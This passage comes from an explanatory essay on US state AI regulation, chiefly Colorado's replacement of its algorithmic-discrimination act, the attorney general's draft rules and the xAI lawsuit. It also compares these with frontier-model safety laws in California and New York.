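Health care was on Colorado's list, so the dentist is a better test. A chatbot that copies an agreed price onto an invoice still wouldn't have made the practice's software high-risk, because the price has already been decided and the chatbot's output can't change it. The effect on the patient's access to care, or on its cost or terms, also had to be material or similarly significant, and changing the invoice's wording has no such effect. It would be different if the chatbot decided which patients could pay in instalments.

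The pricing model might well have been covered. It could raise the cost of care for some patients, and if it used age or disability to predict their needs, the increases might fall on protected groups. But the dentist's model would then closely resemble the bank's loan model, and Ball accepts that an assessment may be sensible for that kind of system.

Colorado's exemption for small deployers might also have excused a small practice from the assessment, but a dentist who built a pricing model from the practice's own patient records would probably not have qualified.

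Ball also wrote in January that developers would usually have to write impact assessments. Colorado's act gave that duty only to deployers, while developers supplied information to help them. An analysis from the New Mexico Legislature describes the same division. Ball's February essay put the duty on the business using the system, which is right for Colorado. Who has this duty matters for his wider claim that the bills could weaken the development of advanced AI, because the developer of a general-purpose model would not have had to predict and assess thousands of uses. Even the developer's duty of care covered only uses that the developer intended or had contracted for.

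Part of the objection holds despite these corrections. Ball asked whether using ChatGPT to filter résumés would count as a substantial factor and answered, "Maybe!" Under Colorado's definition, it almost certainly would have, because the recruiter would be using AI-generated content about applicants as a basis for deciding whom to interview. In a company with 2,000 employees, any manager could therefore have created a high-risk system simply by using a chatbot to screen applicants. The company would have needed to forbid such uses, or find out about them and assess them.

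Ball predicted that companies would respond with central approval committees, inflexible policies and surveillance of staff, which seems plausible for large employers. A dedicated hiring tool normally goes through a purchasing department, where someone can ask for the vendor's documents, whereas every employee may already have access to a chatbot. The National Law Review notes that Colorado allowed one assessment to cover a comparable set of systems. This would have helped an employer with three similar ranking tools more than one whose staff used a single chatbot for hiring, lending and customer complaints. Nobody knows how large the burden would have been, because Colorado's duties never took effect.

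Ball's two remedies, exempting general-purpose models completely and defining discrimination by intent, would have removed much more than the surplus paperwork. Under the exemption, an employer could have avoided the law by replacing its hiring software with a chatbot that ranked applicants the same way. The intent definition would have excluded most of the cases that prompted the framework, in which software disadvantages a group without anyone intending it. Texas adopted a similar definition.

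### Was existing law enough?

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a business lobby, also made Youngkin's first argument when it asked him for a veto on 19 February. It wrote that states should rely on existing laws first and add new rules only where those laws fell short. That summer a task force of the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that writes model bills, approved a rival text. According to MultiState's *AI Takes Center Stage at State Legislative Gatherings* (2025), the text reaffirms that discrimination is illegal whatever technology a company uses, and it protects developers who neither intend discrimination nor knowingly assist it.

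Supporters of the framework did not dispute that existing law applied, but they wanted companies to look for discrimination before anybody sued. In his February essay, Ball acknowledges that prevention is the new element in the bills and asks whether it is worth the cost. To estimate that cost, he cites the Center for European Policy Studies, which found that the EU AI Act could increase a company's spending on AI by as much as 17%, and more typically by 5–15%.

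That figure is a rough guide at best. The European law requires conformity assessments, which Colorado's did not, so the estimate may be too high for the American bills. The estimate also predates ChatGPT, and Ball thinks general-purpose models could raise the cost. He expected private lawsuits to add to the cost in some states, including Virginia, but Virginia's bill as passed left enforcement to the attorney general.

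On the benefits, Ball cited a Washington Post survey of police departments that found eight false arrests caused by facial recognition. Arrests were not among Colorado's consequential decisions, so the count is little evidence for or against the framework. His other example, a system that hospitals used, is more relevant. It learned from past spending on patients, and because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, it recommended less care for them. Ball regards this as a badly designed product that existing law could deal with once someone discovered the problem. An assessment covering what data the system used, and whether it predicted medical need or past spending, might have found the problem before it affected any patient. It is much harder to know whether a hospital would have examined those questions or just filled in the form.

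Companies may also disclose little even when a law requires it. New York City requires employers that use hiring tools to publish a bias audit and notify applicants, but in 2024 Wright and colleagues found that only about 5% of the employers they studied had posted an audit and about 3% a notice. The figures are from the law's early period, and some of the other employers may have had nothing to post. Ball himself reports that critics complain employers can avoid the city's rules with even cursory human review.

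Colorado's broader "substantial factor" test would have closed part of that gap. But employers would still have applied the test themselves, and an applicant who received no notice would have had little reason to suspect that one was due. The New York figures are therefore a reason to doubt any disclosure duty that nobody checks. They do not measure whether audits make hiring fairer or whether applicants act on the notices they receive.

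The warning became more relevant during 2025, because legislators were moving from requiring assessments to requiring notices. Gluck and colleagues found disclosure requirements in eight of the laws and regulations adopted that year, and far fewer duties to assess or manage risk. Consumer and labour advocates argue that people can better use their existing rights if they know AI was involved. That is probably true of someone who already suspects discrimination. But a disparate impact claim depends on how the software ranked the other applicants, and a notice that software ranked them does not disclose this.

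### The Future of Privacy Forum withdraws

Critics also attacked the bills' origins. Ball argued in February that the Future of Privacy Forum helped export European technology regulation to American statehouses. He pointed out that nearly every legislator on the steering committee had introduced a bill on algorithmic discrimination, that the bills often used identical language and that the organisation's staff had written broadly supportive articles. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, accused the organisation in an op-ed for Fox News (2025) of drafting state bills to preserve President Biden's AI policy. He also said federal agencies had committed nearly $5 million to the organisation.

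The organisation's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, had already described its role differently in *2025 May be the Year of AI Legislation* (Polonetsky, 2025). He wrote that several lawmakers had asked it in 2023 to act as a facilitator, and that it neither drafted bills nor pressed lawmakers towards any particular approach. On 25 February he announced that the Future of Privacy Forum would stop supporting the Working Group. He denied that it worked "to import European-style regulation into US states" and agreed with Vice President JD Vance that the European model would not suit America. He wrote that the federal grants paid for other work. He also said that the organisation had no part in the Texas bill, on which Capriglione had worked with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank.

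Polonetsky said the withdrawal was meant to stop "misperceptions" about the group from damaging the organisation's reputation. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, suspected a different reason. In a letter of 7 April, the Senate Commerce Committee (2025) asked the organisation for details of its grants, staff and meetings with the group. Cruz noted that the organisation had retitled a 2024 press release about the grants, removing a reference to Biden's executive order on AI. He wondered whether the withdrawal was connected to President Trump's orders cancelling that policy and ending "equity-related" grants. The sequence of events fits his suspicion, but he offered no direct evidence for it.

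The matching exclusions prove the critics right that the bills borrowed from Europe, but they don't show who did the borrowing. Legislators could have copied the European text themselves or from each other's bills, and the staff of a convening organisation can influence a bill without drafting it. The group's confidentiality rule left outsiders with no good way to check, and Cruz complained that the organisation had refused to name any members beyond the steering committee.

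According to Gluck and colleagues, civil society groups responded to the European comparison by arguing that Colorado's act and Virginia's bill were much narrower than the EU AI Act and that shared definitions hid large differences in substance. The politics were also inconsistent, since Texas and Montana, both Republican-led, passed laws on government use of AI with prohibitions resembling those in the European act.

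There seems to be no public record of the Working Group meeting under its own name after the Future of Privacy Forum left. MultiState's survey of the organisations through which state lawmakers were debating AI in summer 2025 does not mention the group. On 26 September 2025, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy held the first meeting of a State AI Policy Forum for legislators and their staff. The forum resembles the Working Group in that legislators on a steering committee guide the choice of topics and the Chatham House Rule applies (Kshirsagar 2025, *The State AI Policy Forum*). But Kshirsagar does not present it as a successor, and Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* calls it a new group. Its stated purpose is to build knowledge, and it has no model bill to promote.

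## 2026: Colorado's narrower law and the separate laws for frontier models

### From delay to repeal

Governor Polis signed SB 24-205 in May 2024 expecting lawmakers to fix it before it took effect, but a year later they had changed nothing. In May 2025 Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser, Denver's mayor and three of Colorado's members of Congress asked them to postpone the act until January 2027, according to the complaint that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI (2026), later filed against the act. Attempts to amend it failed in the regular session and again in a special session in August, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Lawmakers only delayed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

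A working group that Polis had formed then proposed the revisions that led to SB 26-189. Rodriguez, who wrote the 2024 act, also sponsored its replacement. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported that the bill had broad support from both parties. Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, 47 days before the old act would have taken effect. The new act applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

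### What the new act keeps

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaces the term "high-risk AI system" with "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT). ADMT is technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or ranking, that helps someone make a decision about an individual.

The main duties apply only if the technology materially influences a consequential decision. Its output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, whereas the 2024 act required only that it could affect the outcome. If a recruiter reads the software's ranking but sets it aside and chooses interviewees from the applications alone, the employer could now argue that the new act does not apply. Most screening tools will still be covered, because the definition lists ranking and scoring as ways of affecting an outcome.

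The act drops legal services from the list of sensitive areas and expressly excludes advertising, which the 2024 act did not mention. It also exempts most health-care providers in Colorado, except as employers. Ball's dentist, whose model suggests new prices, would probably have to give patients only a general notice that the practice uses advanced technology.

A general chatbot falls outside the act if nobody intends it for consequential decisions and its use policy prohibits that use. A recruiter who asks a chatbot to rank résumés presumably intends it for such a decision, so the employer is probably still covered. The chatbot's maker has no duty to supply documents unless it marketed, configured or licensed the product for that purpose.

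| Duty | SB 24-205 (never in force) | SB 26-189 (from 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Developers and deployers | None |
| Risk management program | Most deployers | None |
| Impact assessment and yearly review | Most deployers | None |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Developers and deployers | None |
| Developer's documents | Uses, training data, limits, testing and bias checks | Uses, training data, limits, and instructions for monitoring and human review |
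| Notice before a decision | Purpose and description of the system | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Principal reasons, the system's contribution, and the data's type and source | The decision and the system's role, within 30 days; data details on request |
| Correction | Incorrect personal data | Incorrect personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
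| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| Records | Assessments, for three years after last use | Evidence of compliance, for three years after each decision |

In the hiring example, the employer would still have to notify the 1,000 applicants, explain the outcome to the 745 it rejected, and offer them correction and human review. But neither the employer nor the vendor would have to check whether the tool advanced women less often than men. Both could still face a discrimination claim under existing law.

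The new act requires courts hearing cases under Colorado's discrimination laws to divide fault between developer and deployer according to what each did wrong. It also generally voids contracts that make one pay for the other's discrimination. A vendor therefore can't use its terms of sale to pass its share of the liability to the employer. This gives the vendor some reason to test its product, even though the act no longer requires it to describe any tests.

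Companies lose the rebuttable presumption and the affirmative defense. Instead, the attorney general must usually give them 60 days to correct a violation before suing, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This requirement expires in 2030. Small deployers also lose their exemption, though it mostly excused them from duties that no longer exist.

### Workable rules or lost prevention

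The case for the change is that companies can tell what the new act requires. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes the long-standing complaint that the 2024 act was too complex and burdensome. The privacy-law blog Byte Back points out that the new act replaces "material legal or similarly significant effect" with a more concrete test, based on whether a decision concerns someone's access, eligibility, selection or compensation. It is also much easier for an employer to verify that it sent an explanation within 30 days than to judge whether its care was reasonable.

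EPIC objects that the legislature removed the parts meant to prevent harm: the duty of care, risk management, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. It also thinks the exemptions cover many of the organisations most likely to use such technology. The first objection seems right, because explanations and reviews come after a decision and help one person at a time. A woman rejected for a job could correct an error in her work history and still have no way to learn that the tool penalised career breaks.

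Whether Colorado has lost much in practice is harder to say, because the old duties never took effect.

### The attorney general's draft rules

The legislature left much of the detail to Weiser, who must adopt rules by 1 January 2027. His department filed a first draft on 11 August 2026, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, and issued an interim draft on 6 October.

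The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would restore the requirement to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision, which the act itself does not mention. A company could cite an applicant's credit score and length of employment, but not simply its "internal standards". It would also have to disclose any score it relied on, the data behind that score, and any inference it made about the person, such as socioeconomic status inferred from a job history and an address.

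One clause might help prevent discrimination. A deployer would violate the act if it could not explain how the technology influenced the decision and used the person's data. An employer with an opaque ranking tool would have to get an explanation from the vendor or stop using it. Although the clause would not require deployers to look for discrimination, the employer in the example could hardly explain its rejections without learning that the tool gave points for an unbroken work history.

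Under the draft, the human reviewer must, where feasible, be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did, and no ADMT may assist. The company would have 45 days to finish the review. It could refuse a review as commercially unreasonable only if it proved this with specific evidence. In one of the department's examples, a shop's software refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked as designed and that the customer's credit score was too low, and need not look at the underlying evidence. Some human reviews may therefore check only that the software applied its rules correctly.

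The hardest question was again how much the software must contribute to a decision. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* reports that the department asked the public which of two tests to use. According to Crenshaw's (2026) *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, an output is presumed under the resulting October draft to have had a material influence if it concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it and the decision was consistent with it. The company can rebut this presumption, for example by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information.

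Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful recruiter may agree with the software for independent reasons. That is true, and it may discourage some employers from adding a reviewer. But an outsider would see the same agreement if the recruiter rubber-stamped every ranking, and only the employer has the records that could distinguish the two cases. Requiring the employer to produce those records seems a reasonable response to the problem civil rights groups raised about "controlling factor" in 2024.

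At the public hearing on 26 October, business groups complained about conflicts with existing laws and the short time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months after the final rules. It also objected to having to name every source of personal data, including the sources a data broker used, because the act requires only "types, categories, and sources". EPIC testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility.

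The department has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. It may have little choice, since the legislature gave it $46,190 to carry out the act in the 2026–27 fiscal year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post.

### The xAI lawsuit

xAI sued Weiser on 9 April 2026, while SB 24-205 was still due to take effect. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims, based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. xAI objected in particular that the act's definition of algorithmic discrimination exempted the use of AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. On 24 April the US government joined the case on xAI's side. It argued that companies would have to adjust their systems by race and sex to remove disparities, and that the act was therefore itself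 discriminatory. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* called this the Trump administration's first move in court to limit state regulation of AI.

Three days later, the magistrate judge approved a pause that the parties had requested (Chung, 2026, *Minute Order*). Weiser may not begin an investigation or enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned motion for a preliminary injunction. The pause also covers any replacement law passed in the 2026 session, including SB 26-189.

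Law firms have described the order in conflicting ways. Davis Wright Tremaine said xAI had to file the motion by 11 June, but the order allows 28 days after the "final adoption of rulemaking", and the docket showed no such motion by 16 November. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* described a promise not to enforce the act against xAI, but the order doesn't limit the promise to xAI and seems to protect every company.

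The act can therefore take effect on 1 January 2027 without any immediate risk of enforcement. If Weiser adopted the rules on 31 December, xAI could wait until 28 January to file its motion, and the court would then need time to decide. Because the order depends on when a violation occurs, Weiser could not later penalise a company for ignoring the act in January.

The repeal has also weakened the lawsuit. SB 26-189 omits the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the diversity exemption, which were central to the equal protection claim. EPIC thinks some or all of the claims may be moot. xAI may amend its complaint, but it would need different arguments to challenge a requirement to tell people that software helped to reject them.

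### Connecticut's 2026 law

Connecticut, where the framework began, now has an AI law too. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, calls it the CART Act and reports that its first duties began on 1 October 2026. Under one of them, employers must disclose whether AI played a part in large layoffs when they give the advance notice required by the federal WARN Act.

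Like the framework, this duty addresses jobs and rests on the principle that people should know when AI affects them. Unlike a notice about a consequential decision, it explains a layoff as a whole. A worker could learn that AI contributed to the job cuts without learning whether software chose whom to lay off, and a WARN notice gives no one a right to correct data or appeal.

### Laws about the model instead of the decision

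While the framework was losing its preventive duties, California and New York were passing frontier-model safety laws, which put duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models to prevent catastrophic harm. California's legislature passed the first prominent bill of this kind, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He signed a milder bill, SB 53, a year later. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition of amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

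| | Colorado, SB 24-205 | California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Use in a consequential decision | Training with over 10²⁶ operations, costing over $100 million | Training with over 10²⁶ operations | Training with over 10²⁶ operations |
| Harm | Unlawful discrimination | Mass casualties, or damage of at least $500 million | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Catastrophic harm, defined much as in SB 53 |
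| Who has duties | Developers and deployers | Developers, and some duties for computing providers | Developers; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Main documents | Impact assessments, system documentation, notices | Safety protocol, yearly outside audit | Published safety framework, report on each new model, incident reports | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
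| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general; penalties tied to training cost | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The triggers differ because the two kinds of law deal with different uncertainties. A hiring tool is risky because of what an employer does with it, and even a simple statistical model trained on a few thousand old applications can discriminate. Training such a model would take a tiny fraction of California's threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A very large model might help someone make a biological weapon even if no employer or bank ever uses it. Nobody can list all its uses in advance, so lawmakers use the amount of computation as a rough sign of what it may be able to do.

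Both kinds of law can apply to one product. If an employer in Colorado ranks applicants with a leading chatbot, the chatbot's developer has duties under SB 53 and the employer has duties under SB 26-189. But the employer would learn almost nothing from the developer's safety framework about whether the rankings disadvantage women, because SB 53 does not require the framework to address that.

In his veto message, Newsom criticised SB 1047 for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, which amounts to asking for something closer to the framework's trigger. SB 53 kept the computing threshold and mainly changed developers' duties. SB 1047 would have required reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, the ability to shut a model down and outside audits. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish their own safety framework, follow it and report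 serious incidents. New York made a similar change when amendments to the RAISE Act removed a prohibition, in the version its legislature passed in June 2025, on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Colorado's SB 26-189 went further in the same direction, since it does not require deployers to assess the risk of discrimination. SB 53 still requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks, and they can be fined for breaking their published commitments.

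Before passing SB 24-205, Colorado's legislature cut duties for general-purpose models from the bill, such as having a copyright policy. Even those duties would have done little to prevent catastrophic harm.

### Why the difference matters in Congress

The Trump administration has opposed both kinds of state law. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and a proposed national framework followed in March 2026, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Only Congress can replace state AI laws with a general federal rule. Its first major attempt, a ten-year moratorium that Republicans proposed in 2025, would have covered most state regulation of AI without distinguishing between the two kinds. Polis supported the moratorium, while Weiser was one of 40 attorneys general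 who opposed it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

A draft federal bill of June 2026 would have barred state laws on the development of AI models but not on their use. California's and New York's safety laws would have been at risk, because they regulate how companies train and release models. Colorado's requirements for notices, explanations and human reviews would probably have survived, because they concern how an employer or a bank uses the technology.

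The documents Colorado requires from developers are harder to classify. They describe training data, which seems to be part of development, but a company must provide them only if it offers its product for consequential decisions. The developer's duty of care in the 2024 act would have been more vulnerable, because meeting it could have required a company to change how it built its system.

More recent proposals in Congress would leave states more room to regulate AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three, including bills from Representative Lori Trahan and Senator Adam Schiff. Each would let the federal government block dangerous frontier models, and none would override stronger state laws. None had become law by 4 December 2026.
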